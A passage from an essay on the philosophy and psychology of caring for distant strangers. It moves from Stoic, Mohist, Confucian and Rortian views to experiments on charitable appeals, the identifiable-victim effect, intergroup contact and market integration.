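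Hierocles thought these names both show concern and strengthen it. He admitted that goodwill weakens as blood ties become more distant, but thought we could reach a fair balance by working to shorten the distance. Sorabji (2024) notes in *An Application of Social oikeiōsis (Affiliation) to Other Humans* that people in India may still call their cousins brothers, and that English people may call an unrelated older woman "Auntie".

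Hierocles's exercise brings everyone closer but keeps them in the same order. If the reader of the email moves everyone in by one circle, he treats the child in Yemen as he used to treat people of his own ethnic group, but that group has moved closer too. Hierocles doesn't tell him to repeat the exercise until the circles merge. The detailed instructions also cover only relatives, since they come from a treatise on how to treat one's family. Elsewhere Hierocles says that nature makes us eager to befriend everyone, but he calls it complete madness to court strangers while neglecting one's own brothers.

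The exercise is based on the Stoic theory of *oikeiōsis*, which Sorabji translates as "affiliation", the process by which a creature comes to treat something as its own. It begins with an animal's attachment to its own body. In a passage quoted by Sorabji, the Roman writer Cicero reports the Stoic argument that nature makes parents love their children, that the fellowship of all human beings grows from this love, and that the mere fact that someone is human should therefore keep others from seeing him as alien. The argument is missing a step, because parents can love their own children without caring about anyone else's.

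Sorabji doubts that this kind of thinking explains why neighbours brought each other food during the Covid pandemic. He thinks it might have been more useful earlier, to legislators working on job security, the minimum wage and school meals. That seems right, because a legislator makes rules for people she will never meet, and going through the circles one by one might remind her whom she has left out.

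### Mozi and impartial care

Mozi, a Chinese philosopher of the fifth century BC, lived when states were constantly attacking one another. He proposed that people care for other states, other families and other people as they care for their own state, their own family and themselves. A ruler who regarded the neighbouring state as his own would not invade it, and a man who regarded another family as his own would not rob it. Translators call this "impartial care" or "universal love".

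Mozi defends impartial care by its benefits. According to the *Mozi*, the collected writings of his school, partiality leads to war, robbery and neglect, whereas impartial care would bring peace and provide for old people who have no children. The *Mozi* also describes a soldier who is leaving on a dangerous campaign and must entrust his family to one of two friends. One friend looks after other people's families as he does his own, while the other thinks this is absurd and lets his friends go hungry. Mozi says that even people who scoff at impartial care would choose the first friend, so their choices contradict their words.

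The example leaves out a third friend, who would feed his own children first and then the soldier's. Many soldiers would trust him. The example also shows only that I want *other people* to be impartial, which is easy to want because I gain from it. Mozi answers that a son who wants others to be good to his parents should start by being good to theirs, because people return kindness. That may work between neighbours, but it gives the reader of the email no reason to help the child, whose family will never be able to look after the reader's parents.

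Mozi replies to the objection that nobody could practise impartial care by arguing that people have done harder things to please their rulers. When a king of Chu admired slim waists, his courtiers cut down to one meal a day and had to lean on walls to stand up. Mozi thinks people would take to impartial care just as readily if rulers praised and rewarded it. The story is good evidence that rewards change behaviour, but weaker evidence that they change what people care about, because the courtiers could have starved themselves for a promotion without sharing the king's taste.

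### Mengzi and extension

Mengzi, a follower of Confucius who lived about a century after Mozi, accused Mozi's school of doing away with fathers, because a man who cares for everybody alike treats his father as one more person. A Mohist called Yi Zhi replied that care has no degrees, though we begin by practising it on our parents. Mengzi asked whether Yi Zhi believed that a man feels the same affection for his neighbour's baby as for his brother's. He complained that Yi Zhi had given morality two roots when it naturally has only one. On a common reading, the two roots are natural affection and a separate doctrine of equal care.

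The charge about fathers is unfair, since the Mohists wanted sons to honour their parents and argued that impartial care would benefit parents most. But the question about the babies is a good one. Yi Zhi thinks the family is only where care starts, while Mengzi thinks family love produces the rest of our care, so that if we ignore its special strength, we undermine our care for everyone else.

*Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes versus Extending Your Concern* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) describes Mengzi's method, which starts from concern a person already feels. Mengzi says that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion, and not because they wanted to please the parents, gain a good reputation or avoid hearing the child cry. He doesn't claim that everyone would run to help. The feeling is only the "sprout" of benevolence, which a person then has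 to cultivate.

Mengzi tried to teach King Xuan of Qi to care for his people, but the king doubted that someone like him could. The people of Yan had welcomed his invading army with food and soup, and he had killed them and plundered their goods. Mengzi reminded him that he had once seen a frightened ox being led to sacrifice, couldn't bear to look at it, and ordered his men to take a sheep instead. Mengzi told him that a king who can pity an ox can pity his subjects, just as a man who can see the tip of a hair can see a cartload of firewood, and that he only had to extend the feeling to them.

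Schwitzgebel compares this method with the Golden Rule of treating others as we would want them to treat us. Both can be applied to the child in Yemen.

| | Golden Rule | Extension |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | If I were starving, I would want someone to send food. | If my niece were starving, I would want someone to feed her. |
| Linking step | I should treat others as I would want them to treat me. | The child in Yemen is farther away, but she is like my niece in the ways that matter. |
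| Result | So I will send her food. | So I want someone to feed her too. |

The Golden Rule assumes only that people care about themselves, while extension assumes that nearly everyone already cares about somebody else without reasoning their way to it. Hierocles is closer to the Golden Rule because he puts the self at the centre of his circles, whereas Confucians start with the family.

Schwitzgebel prefers extension, partly because it takes less imagination. To use the Golden Rule well, I have to imagine having another person's wishes as well as her circumstances. The psychologist Martin Hoffman found that children can't reliably do anything this complicated until they are between six and nine. If I love cherry pie and you hate it, the rule tells me to serve it at your party unless I first imagine hating it, and it would be simpler to ask what you like. Schwitzgebel also finds it a little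 self-centred to always start from oneself when thinking about others. Extension can also lead from concern for others to concern for oneself. A woman who never takes a holiday may realise that she would want one for her father, and so deserves one herself. By the Golden Rule, she might conclude that her father doesn't need one either.

Extending concern from people we know to strangers can also mislead us. My niece loves a certain board game, but a child in Yemen may have no use for it, and Schwitzgebel accepts that such inferences are risky. This kind of mistake is a small example of the ignorance that critics of aid complain about.

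The bigger difficulty is the linking step, because anyone who thinks it matters that a girl is *my* niece will deny that the two girls are alike in the relevant ways. Schwitzgebel points out that Singer's pond argument has the same core as Mengzi's extension, so it meets the same resistance. Bryan Van Norden, whom he cites, adds that if consistency is the only aim, a person could achieve it by caring less about those nearby. King Xuan, for example, could have been consistent by letting the ox go to its death. To rule that out, Mengzi must also claim that the pity was good and the indifference was the mistake.

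### What an appeal to one's own child can do

Schwitzgebel and his colleagues also tested arguments for giving to charity. Online participants each read one of ninety arguments, most of them by professional philosophers and psychologists, and could then donate some of a surprise $10 bonus. An independent coder classified six of the arguments as using extension. Readers of those six gave $3.86 on average, compared with $3.38 for readers of the others. Readers of the eight arguments that relied on taking someone else's perspective gave $3.29, compared with $3.43 for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

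The researchers thought of the comparison involving extension arguments only after they had the results. About nine thousand people took part, which makes the averages precise, but there were only six extension arguments, so one or two unusually well-written ones could account for the gap.

The argument that won an earlier round of the contest, by Matthew Lindauer and Peter Singer, concerned trachoma, a curable infection that slowly blinds people. A gift of $25 can prevent someone from going blind. Most parents would pay $25,000 or more to save their own child's sight, and Lindauer and Singer argue that the suffering of children in poor countries surely matters more than a thousandth as much.

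This argument doesn't require anyone to be impartial. Suppose a father cares five hundred times as much about his daughter as about a stranger's child, and would pay $25,000 to save her sight. Saving the stranger's child's sight is then worth $50 to him, so he should give the $25 it costs. The argument fails only for someone who cares more than a thousand times as much about his own child. Such people may exist, but few people would be comfortable defending that ratio aloud.

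### Rorty and "people like us"

Schwitzgebel distinguishes extension, which relies on a stranger's similarity to someone I care about, from widening the group I identify with, which relies on the stranger and me belonging to the same "us". The American philosopher Richard Rorty was the best-known defender of widening the group. According to Fernandes in *Richard Rorty On Rights*, Rorty's 1993 lecture for Amnesty argues that we cannot justify human rights, that reason is useless for promoting them, and that we should put our energy into "sentimental education" instead.

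Rorty's lecture *Human Rights, Rationality, and Sentimentality* begins with the journalist David Rieff's reports from the war in Bosnia. A Serb guard had driven a van over Muslim prisoners who lay on the ground waiting for interrogation. Rieff wrote that the Serbs no longer regarded the Muslims as human. Rorty argues that the guard could sincerely agree that all human beings have rights, because he didn't count his prisoners as human. Philosophers have tried to ground rights in something all people share, such as reason, but such a theory would not have stopped the guard.

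Rorty proposed starting with the people someone already thinks of as "us" and extending that group through detailed accounts of outsiders' lives. Eurozine's *Rorty and the democratic power of the novel* quotes him assigning this task to journalism, ethnography, docudrama, comic books and especially novels. The stories bring out small resemblances. For example, a woman in the story is also far from home, and her mother would also grieve for her. The stories may also change how readers see themselves, so that a Norwegian who reads a novel about a mother in Yemen thinks of herself less as a Norwegian and more as a parent. Like Hume, Rorty relied on vivid description, and he thought the bare fact that someone is human moves hardly anyone.

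Rorty added that people need security before they can listen, because those who fear for their own families have little attention to spare for a stranger's. He applied the same view to politics in *Liberalism, Sympathy and Security*, where he says that liberals include believers and atheists, followers of Kant and of Mill, and that they share a set of emotional responses rather than a world-view.

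Rorty's argument about what moves people is strong, but the guard's prisoners had a claim on him whether or not he would ever have read a novel that made him sympathize with them. A theory of rights can explain that claim even if the guard would have laughed at the theory. Rorty thought looking for such a foundation was a waste of time, but without one he cannot say that the guard was mistaken about his prisoners, only that the guard's upbringing had left him without sympathy for them.

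Sentimental education also has practical limits. A shopper can cry over a novel about a garment worker without learning which trade rule or contractor is to blame. *Suffering, Sympathy, and Security*, a reassessment of Rorty, therefore proposes combining his emphasis on feeling with an analysis of who is responsible when people's rights go unmet. Young and Pogge try to provide something close to that analysis. People also need laws and courts, most of all when others fail to sympathize with them.

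The political theorist Norman Geras attacked a different part of Rorty's philosophy, his rejection of the idea that true statements match the way the world is. In *Language, Truth and Justice*, Geras argues that without this idea victims have only a story and lose their strongest means of protest, which is to say what really happened. Rorty could reply that courts and reporters tell true accounts from false ones every day without a philosophical theory of truth. Still, sentimental education works equally well with false stories, and the guard had probably heard many of those about Muslims.

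### World citizens and conversation

In *Patriotism and Cosmopolitanism* (1994), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum criticised Rorty's call for the American left to take more pride in their country. She proposes that schools teach children to see themselves first as citizens of the world. Children would start from the fact that every human being can reason and make moral choices. They would then study other countries' histories and problems, and use what they learn to question their own way of life. An American pupil might discover, for example, that if everyone lived as Americans do, it would cause an ecological disaster. This should help her recognise obligations she already had.

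Nussbaum borrows Hierocles's concentric circles of concern, so her pupils don't have to give up their families or countries. She thinks parents should give their own children special care, mainly because children do badly when everyone is equally responsible for all of them. This is close to Goodin's view, and it has the same trouble explaining why a father owes something to his daughter in particular.

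Like Rorty, Nussbaum values novels. But she thinks a story helps the reader notice a worth that the stranger already had, while Rorty thinks it brings the stranger into the reader's "us". So if a pupil reads about a child in Yemen and is bored, Nussbaum, unlike Rorty, can say the pupil has failed to notice the child's worth.

Kwame Anthony Appiah's proposal in *Cosmopolitanism* (2006) is less ambitious. He recommends conversation across differences, which includes reading other people's books and watching their films. Two people start from something they have in common, such as a football team or a worry about their sons. They only need to get used to each other, not to agree about values or find that they are alike underneath. Appiah thinks Americans became more accepting of gay people largely in this way, and less through argument. He also notes that people can often agree on what to do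 while disagreeing about why.

Appiah's method doesn't make concern depend on likeness, since part of the pleasure of talking to a stranger is finding out how she differs. But it needs an opening and a willing partner, and the reader of the email will never talk to more than a handful of Yemenis. Appiah doesn't think our duties depend on these conversations. He rejects Singer's more demanding principle, but holds that everyone matters and that each of us owes a fair share of what it would take to meet people's basic needs.

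### People who hid Jews

In *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity* (1989), Rorty also makes a testable claim about the Danes and Italians who hid Jewish neighbours from the Nazis. He guesses that few of them, if asked, would have given as their reason that Jews were fellow human beings. They would usually have given a more local reason, that this man was a fellow Jutlander or a fellow Milanese, a member of the same profession, or another parent of small children.

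Geras (1995), in *Richard Rorty and the Righteous Among the Nations*, checked Rorty's claim against research on rescuers and the rescuers' own accounts. He found that the researchers disagreed about much else but all contradicted Rorty on this point. *Universals of man*, a review of Geras's book in Times Higher Education, reports that most of the rescuers' accounts point to the feeling that the victims were simply fellow human beings.

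Rorty predicted what rescuers would say, so their testimony is the right evidence for testing his prediction, though it is imperfect. Many rescuers spoke decades later, after others had praised them in universal terms, and people don't always know why they acted. First Things' *Remembering the Rescuers* expects them to protest that they were ordinary people who had done something perfectly natural, and "he was a human being" may sometimes be a modest way of refusing praise. Still, the testimony counts against Rorty's prediction, which was only a guess.

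As a boy in Poland, Samuel Oliner survived because a Catholic woman helped him hide. He later interviewed rescuers with his wife Pearl and a team of colleagues. *The Altruistic Personality* (1988) classifies what prompted 406 rescuers to help for the first time.

| What prompted the first act of help | Share of rescuers |
|---|---|
| The norms of a group they belonged to or looked up to, as when a pastor asked his congregation to take people in | 52% |
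| Empathy with a person in distress | 37% |
| Their own moral principles | 11% |

More than half of the rescuers fall in the first row, the Oliners' largest category, and acted out of loyalty to their own group. A Dutch farmer who took in a Jewish family because his church expected it didn't have to think of them as members of his church, or as people like him in any other way. This category therefore supports Rorty less than it seems to, because his hypothesis is about how rescuers saw the victims, not what the rescuers' communities expected of them.

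The figures also don't support the view that principle was the main motive, since it prompted only about one rescuer in nine. They are consistent with Geras's evidence if many rescuers believed that any human being deserved help but acted on that belief only when someone asked them or when a frightened person stood in front of them. The figures cover only what prompted the first act of help. Hiding a family could go on for years, and someone who began out of pity may have continued on principle. The Oliners also had to interpret long interviews to place each person in a single category, so the ranking of the motives matters more than the exact percentages.

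### People who stay unlike us

Suppose a Norwegian town holds monthly dinners for residents and Yemeni families who have moved there, and after a year most residents find Yemenis much less foreign. The rival accounts of obligation describe this change differently.

An impartialist would say the dinners only removed a bias. In *Fellow-Citizens, Foreigners, and Statistical Lives*, published in Practical Ethics, the philosopher Roger Crisp discusses the British public's concern for four miners trapped in Wales. He imagines people who care more about anyone born on a Tuesday, and suspects that being a fellow citizen may matter just as little. Still, he would build on the concern for the miners and extend it to foreigners rather than try to eliminate it, because trying to become impartial all at once would probably backfire. One commenter calls this a cop-out, since money spent on a mine rescue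 can't also go to more effective aid abroad. Crisp replies that people who could leave miners underground would probably do less for distant strangers too.

On the view that relationships create duties, the dinners may also have given residents and the families they befriended duties to each other. A theorist of exchange would instead expect the wariness to fade as residents rented flats to the newcomers, hired them and bought their bread.

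Suppose one of the newcomers, Salem, comes to the first dinner and hates it. He thinks the music is indecent, he won't shake hands with women, and he doesn't want to be anybody's friend. Geras saw the danger for people like Salem. Johnson, in *The affinities of Richard Rorty and Edward Bellamy*, quotes Geras's warning that basing a person's moral status only on the current sense of community will serve "every discourse of exclusion under the sun".

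This worry applies most to Rorty's method, which helps outsiders by showing that they are like us, because Salem mostly isn't. Extension can include him if we look for a likeness he can't fail to have, such as feeling cold and hunger. But everyone shares that likeness, so extension then rests on something close to the impartial principle. Under Appiah's method, Salem needn't be like his neighbours, but he does have to talk to them. If his flat burns down in January, neighbours who have learned to help only the people they enjoyed meeting at dinner may leave him in the street, even though he needs shelter as much as their friends would.

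## Whether arguments, stories, contact and trade widen concern

Singer hopes to widen people's concern by argument and Rorty by stories. Appiah recommends conversation, and Hayek thinks trade can turn an enemy into a friend. Researchers have tested something like each of these, usually by giving people a little money and seeing how much they pass on to a stranger. The results show what moves people, but they bear on what people owe only if a further premise, such as "ought implies can", links motivation to duty, or if a new social tie creates a duty by itself.

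### A contest for arguments

With Christopher McVey and Joshua May, Schwitzgebel had repeatedly tried to write arguments that would persuade research participants to donate part of a bonus. Moving stories about children rescued by donations worked, but the arguments never did. He wondered whether the three were just bad at writing arguments, so he and the psychologist Fiery Cushman offered $1,000, half of it for a charity of the winner's choice, for an argument that could beat a control text. Schwitzgebel says they wanted ordinary, dry philosophy without stories, particular individuals or vivid emotion.

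They received about 100 entries, tested 20 of them in April 2020 and took the best five into a second round. Each participant had a one in ten chance of receiving $10 and decided in advance how much of it to donate. The 471 people who read a passage from a school physics textbook gave $2.58 on average. Average donations for the five arguments ranged from $3.32 to $3.98, and were 44 per cent higher overall than for the physics passage. The trachoma argument by Lindauer and Singer came first, but the gaps between the finalists were too small to rank them reliably.

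Another finalist, by Adriano Mannino, asks readers to imagine a red button that gives them $10 and exposes four children to malaria. Most people would refuse to push it. A green button costs them $10 and pays for bed nets that protect four children. Mannino argues that failing to push the green button is very similar to pushing the red one. His readers gave $3.84. He passes quickly over the difference between harming people and not helping them, which Hayek and Gauthier think is crucial. When the results appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected that people could run the same contest for any action they wanted to promote. The objection is right, because a persuasive argument need not be sound. The contest therefore can't show whether Singer's principle is true.

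Lindauer, Mayorga, Singer and colleagues (2020) compared argument and emotion directly in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*. They recruited 1,260 American adults and analysed the answers of the 975 who passed their quality checks. Everyone entered a draw for $100 and said how much of it they would give to a charity that GiveWell rated highly. Some first read a version of the pond argument, with the added point that our stronger feelings for nearby children may be left over from evolving in small groups that distrusted outsiders. Others saw an appeal with a photograph of one poor child, and some saw both.

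| What participants saw | Average gift out of $100 |
|---|---|
| No appeal | $35.66 |
| The argument | $41.83 |
| The photograph | $45.51 |
| The photograph, then the argument | $43.94 |
| The argument, then the photograph | $47.40 |

The evidence that the argument had an effect is weaker than the evidence that the photograph did. In the main analysis, the argument's effect was statistically significant only on a one-sided test. Combining the two did not clearly work better than using either alone.

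After deciding what to give, participants rated their sympathy for children in severe poverty, how close they felt to them, and whether they had a moral responsibility to help. These ratings hardly differed between the groups. The appeals therefore seem to have raised donations without making participants feel closer to the children, much as kidney donors help strangers who still seem distant to them. The argument also did not noticeably change participants' sense of responsibility, which is surprising because it was about obligation. Across all participants, those who felt closer to the children gave somewhat more (a correlation of 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match), but a sense of responsibility predicted donations better (0.40).

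### What makes an argument work

The later test of all ninety contest arguments, which suggested an advantage for extending concern from one's own family, also shows which other features effective arguments shared. Schwitzgebel's *What Types of Argument Convince People* (2024) compares the average gift out of $10 after arguments that had a given feature with the average after arguments that lacked it.

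| The argument mentions | With | Without |
|---|---|---|
| The equality of all people | $3.99 | $3.39 |
| Children | $3.76 | $3.26 |
| How much a little money does for a poor person | $3.65 | $3.25 |
| A particular hardship, such as blindness | $3.56 | $3.23 |
| The luck of being born in a rich country | $3.43 | $3.41 |
| Benefits to the donor | $3.22 | $3.49 |

The top row seems to support the impartial principle, but only four arguments mentioned equality, and one or two strong ones could account for the difference. In their fuller analysis, *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*, Brodie, Nemirow, Schwitzgebel and Cushman put "the equivalence of persons" among the less predictive features. The more predictive ones were children, the specific effects of a gift, and large benefits at low cost. Perhaps readers already agree that all children matter equally, and need to hear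 what their ten dollars would do. Mentioning the luck of where one is born made no difference to readers, although this idea is central to Beitz's case for global justice. Appeals to self-interest may have put people off.

Stories have increased giving more consistently than arguments. Schwitzgebel, McVey and May (2022), in *Engaging Charitable Giving*, ran four experiments with a story about a child whose life had improved thanks to donations. People gave about $1 more out of $10 in every condition that included the story, but only in some of those that relied on argument. The researchers think an appeal works when it absorbs people's emotions, imagination and interest, which is close to Rorty's view. Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath (2025), in *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving*, also found that testimony from someone who had received cash aid raised more than a Singer-style argument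 or the results of an evaluation, although all three raised more than no appeal.

Vieira and colleagues then varied the figures in the evaluation. Readers gave about the same whether the figures described a highly effective programme or one that had barely helped. They may have taken the presence of numbers as a sign that the charity was serious without considering what the numbers meant. Hornsey, Spence and Chapman (2026) found a similar pattern when they combined 124 papers covering 74,797 participants. People who rated a charity as more effective gave more to it, with a correlation of 0.42. But when researchers varied how effective a charity was, the correlation was only 0.03. A likely explanation is that people who want to give to a charity also come to think well of it.

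That finding is a problem for anyone who hopes argument will teach people to follow an impartial principle. Someone who gives ten dollars after reading about the pond, and would have given the same to a useless programme, has responded to the child's need but not to how much good the money would do. But the experiments also help answer the claim that impartial concern is beyond human ability. Many ordinary people gave to distant children after reading a few paragraphs, so they are capable of at least that much. Their giving may also matter on Williams's view of reasons, since reflection seems to have connected the children's needs with something these readers already cared about.

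People made all these gifts from a small windfall, minutes after reading the appeal. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's results, a reader named Doug says several of his students gave to charity after reading *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, but those he followed up did not keep giving after the semester ended. Schwitzgebel replies by citing an earlier survey of professors. Among those who had given anything in 2008, ethicists reported donating about 3.7 per cent of their income, philosophers in other fields 2.6 per cent, and professors outside philosophy 3.6 per cent. Working on moral arguments for a living doesn't appear to make people unusually generous.

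### The child with a name

Charities have long believed that one named child raises more money than a statistic about thousands. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007), people who saw a photograph of Rokia, a poor girl in Mali, gave about twice as much as people who read about the number of Africans in need. Adding the statistics to her photograph reduced donations. Psychologists call the greater generosity toward an identified person the identifiable-victim effect, and it supports Hume's view that vivid particulars arouse sympathy.

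The effect has not held up under closer testing. Maier and colleagues (2024) repeated *Sympathy and callousness* and found no difference, according to FORRT's catalogue of replications. Kogut and Ritov's experiment with one child and a group of eight, which Bloom used against empathy, also failed to replicate with 1,835 Americans. In 2016, Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley had already combined 41 results and found an average correlation of only 0.05. *What Works to Increase Charitable Donations*, which combined 21 earlier reviews, still recommended emphasising individual beneficiaries, though it also estimated that the average fundraising technique has only a small effect, with a correlation of 0.08.

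These failures don't refute the experiments with stories, because a story about how aid changed a child's life tells a reader far more than a name and a face do. They weaken Bloom's claim that empathy favours single victims, at least as a description of how people donate. They also suggest that Unger was too quick to assume that making a need conspicuous would bring in money, or at least that a photograph is not enough.

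*New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake 2026) reports on a wider check by René Bekkers and colleagues in Amsterdam, who found that fewer than 1 per cent of publications on giving repeat an earlier study, and that about 60 per cent of those repetitions reach the same conclusion. Asking people directly for money and matching their gifts both reliably increase giving. Reminding people of their moral values does not, although people with stronger values do give more. The effect of asking directly may partly explain the difference between the stranger at the door and the email about Yemen, since the stranger is there in person and the email is easy to ignore.

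Telling people how much others give is another popular method, and it fits Singer's idea that what we find possible depends on what those around us do. In *Social Norms and Charitable Giving*, Chapman, Spence and colleagues (2026) found that it works for most people, but only in published studies that were not preregistered. That pattern often means that unsuccessful experiments went unpublished.

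By contrast, Chan and Feldman (2025), in *Factors impacting effective altruism*, did replicate the preference for helping one's own group. They repeated a set of older studies with 1,403 Americans and found a preference of about half a standard deviation. So far, researchers have better evidence that this preference exists than that any short appeal can remove it.

### What comes to mind

An appeal can also change which needs people think of, even if it tells them nothing new. Henkel, Oslislo and Schwerter (2026), in *Cues, Attention, and Charitable Giving*, propose a model of how this happens. Suppose a donor must choose between the British Red Cross, which works at home, and the International Red Cross. She wants her money to do as much good as possible, but nobody can consider every need, so she judges by the situations that come to mind. In the model, the chance of thinking of a situation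 depends on how likely it is and on how similar it is to something she has just read, which the researchers call a cue. Let Δ be how much more good the international charity does than the British one in a given situation, and let *S* be that situation's similarity to the cue. Her estimate of the international charity's advantage is then

E[Δ] + Cov(*S*, Δ) / E[*S*]

The first term is the estimate she would make if she gave every situation its proper weight. The second is the distortion, which is positive when the cue resembles situations where the international charity does more good and negative when it resembles situations where the British one does.

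For example, suppose she thinks that homelessness at home and war abroad are equally likely to be the more urgent problem. If it is homelessness, the British charity does 2 units more good, and if it is war, the international charity does 2 units more. Without a cue, she rates the charities equally. Now she reads the word "war", which makes the war case three times as easy to recall as the homelessness case. She gives it a weight of ¾ instead of ½, so the international charity seems ahead by ¾ × 2 − ¼ × 2 = 1 unit. She now prefers the international charity even though she has learned nothing about either one.

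Henkel and his co-authors tested this with 601 people in Britain, who divided £10 between the two charities. Beforehand, some read that one of the possible recipients worked in regions affected by war, and others that one worked locally in Britain. Everyone then read a description of both charities, so both groups had the same information when they chose. Those who had first read about war gave the international charity £5.69, compared with £4.92 in the other group. Asked whom they would most like to help, 65 per cent of the first group and 14 per cent of the second named someone abroad. In a larger experiment with 2,342 people, the cue was unrelated to the charities. Participants learned only that they would later answer a survey about either victims of war or homelessness. Those expecting the survey about war gave the international charity £4.52, compared with £4.03 in the other group.

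The researchers also worked with the German branch of an international aid charity, which wrote to 105,318 regular donors who had supported it for 16 years on average. The letter asked for an additional yearly pledge to help children in emergencies around the world. The standard headline said that the charity needed emergency helpers. The other headline asked for helpers from the donor's own postcode area and said that the charity was looking for generous neighbourhoods. Fundraisers often use such appeals to create team spirit, and an earlier study found that they can help charities that work locally. Here the appeal to neighbours cut the share of donors who pledged by a third, from 0.28 to 0.19 per cent.

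The sample was huge, but pledges were rare, so the comparison rests on about 108 pledges in one group and 126 in the other, larger group. The drop is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the data are consistent with a true reduction of anywhere from about a tenth to a half.

Henkel and colleagues think that naming the neighbourhood made donors think of needs at home. They found a smaller effect online, where telling people they formed a group with others from their postcode area reduced the gift to the international charity from £4.96 to £4.52. It also reduced the share who named someone abroad from 24 to 6 per cent. Donors might instead have relied on their neighbours to make the pledge. The researchers answer that in another experiment with the same pool of donors, telling people how much others had given increased donations.

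They also combined the message about a local group with the announcement of a survey on war or homelessness, and the group message no longer made a significant difference. After the announcement about war, people who also read the group message gave the international charity £4.71, slightly more than the £4.52 from those who didn't. The researchers count this against the theory that local loyalty caused the effect. But it is also hard to reconcile with their own theory, because mentioning the neighbourhood should have turned people's thoughts towards home here too.

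The effect of the German letter didn't last. In the charity's next six rounds of fundraising, donors who had received the neighbourhood version gave as much as the others. In the online experiments, every extra pound for people abroad was a pound less for people in Britain. Cues like these redirect concern briefly but don't widen it. News can do the same on a larger scale. Henkel and colleagues cite research showing that disasters attract more American aid when little else is in the news, and that donors moved money from global causes to local ones during the Covid pandemic.

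This evidence supports Unger's suspicion that our reactions to distant need depend on what happens to hold our attention. A person who doesn't feed the child in Yemen because he has just read about homelessness in his own town has not found a reason to prefer the homeless. In the German study, asking people to act as good neighbours made them less likely to help children far away. This is evidence against assuming that loyalty to a small group naturally grows into concern for a larger one, as people sometimes infer from the concentric circles.

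### Teammates and neighbours

Getting to know someone might have a more lasting effect. In 1954 the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed what is now called the contact hypothesis, that members of different groups become less prejudiced if they meet as equals, work towards a common goal and have the support of those in authority. *The contact hypothesis re-evaluated* (Paluck, Green and Green, 2019) reviewed the 27 experiments that assigned people to contact at random and measured the results at least a day later. On average, contact reduced prejudice by 0.39 standard deviations, so a typical person who had contact was less prejudiced than about 65 per cent of people who had none. But none of the experiments tested whether contact reduces racial or ethnic prejudice in people over 25, and the few with an analysis plan fixed in advance found much weaker effects.

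These averages mostly concern attitudes, and they don't show whether people who befriend one outsider treat other outsiders better. Salma Mousa (2020) tested this in *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*. She randomly assigned Christian footballers displaced by the Islamic State to all-Christian teams or to teams with some Muslim players. After the season, Christians with Muslim teammates were more likely to vote to give a sportsmanship award to a Muslim from another team, to register for a mixed team the next season, and to be training with Muslims six months later.

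Outside football, the same players were not much more likely to visit a restaurant in Mosul, a mostly Muslim city, or to attend a mixed social event, and their opinions of Muslims did not consistently improve. The sportsmanship votes show that their goodwill extended beyond their own teammates, but only to people in the same league.

Contact can also make relations worse. For *Types of Contact* (2021), Matt Lowe recruited 1,261 young men of different castes in rural India and assigned 800 of them to play in cricket leagues. Men who shared a team with players of other castes made more friends across caste lines, favoured their own caste less and traded more efficiently with other castes in an experiment. Playing against men of other castes generally had the opposite effect on friendship and trade. This fits Smith's remark that nearness can breed hostility, though the leagues were beneficial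 overall.

In *Can Social Contact Reduce Prejudice and Discrimination?* (2018), Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren invited young men in Kaduna, a Nigerian city with a history of religious riots, to a computer course lasting several months, in classes that were all Christian, all Muslim or mixed. The mixed classes did not reduce prejudice. But when the men later played games for money with anonymous partners, those from mixed classes discriminated less against the other religion than those from separate classes. This was mainly because the separate classes had made men discriminate more than those who had taken no course. Mixing seems to have prevented a harm that comes from spending months only with one's own group.

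These projects lasted for weeks or months, but people can live near each other for decades. In *The Immigrant Next Door*, Leonardo Bursztyn, Thomas Chaney and colleagues (2024) used the records of large charities to study the effects of this longer exposure in American counties. Counties with many residents of Arab descent may give more to Arab countries because friendlier places attracted more immigrants, so the researchers used history to predict where immigrants would settle. A county that was attracting many migrants from other parts of the world when many people were leaving Arab countries would tend to receive Arab immigrants whatever its residents thought of them.

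They found that long exposure to people of a given ancestry led other residents to donate more to those people's ancestral country. Exposure to Arab Muslims also reduced prejudice against them, increased personal contact and improved residents' knowledge of Islam. Henkel and colleagues cite the study as evidence that contact can change attitudes and generosity if it lasts long enough. Unlike in the football and cricket leagues, the effect clearly extended to people the donors had never met. An American who grew up near Yemeni families may be less likely to delete the email.

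However, contact with one nationality led people to give more to that nation, not to foreigners in general. A country whose people rarely emigrate would gain nothing from it, however poor it was. This resembles the complaint that duties to one's associates leave outsiders worse off. The result relies on the assumption that historical migration patterns affected donations only by changing who lived nearby, which is reasonable but impossible to prove.

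The evidence on contact supports the view that the motive to care about others grows out of relationships. Contact can lead people to care more about particular groups, but they seldom extend that concern to everybody. If relationships also create duties, the evidence on contact bears on what people owe each other, unlike the evidence on cues and photographs. On that view, the Iraqi Christians may have acquired new duties to their Muslim teammates, but their season of football gave them no new tie to the owner of a restaurant in Mosul.

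### Buying and selling

Trade can connect far more people than football teams do. In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010), Joseph Henrich and colleagues tested whether people who rely more on markets treat strangers more fairly. They studied 15 populations, from Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania to a town in rural Missouri. They measured market integration by the share of calories people bought instead of growing, hunting or gathering.

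In one experiment, the dictator game, a person received about a day's local wage and decided how much to give to an anonymous partner, who couldn't respond. Average gifts ranged from about a quarter of the money in some populations to nearly half in others. People in more market-integrated communities gave more, both in this game and in two others. Followers of a world religion, such as Christianity or Islam, also gave more in some of the games.

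The pattern fits Hayek's claim that trade taught people to deal peacefully with those outside their own band. But a comparison of 15 populations can't rule out that other differences between them explain it, or that fair-minded communities found it easier to trade. Players also knew that their anonymous partners came from their own community, so the result doesn't show how a Hadza hunter or a farmer in Missouri would treat someone in another country.

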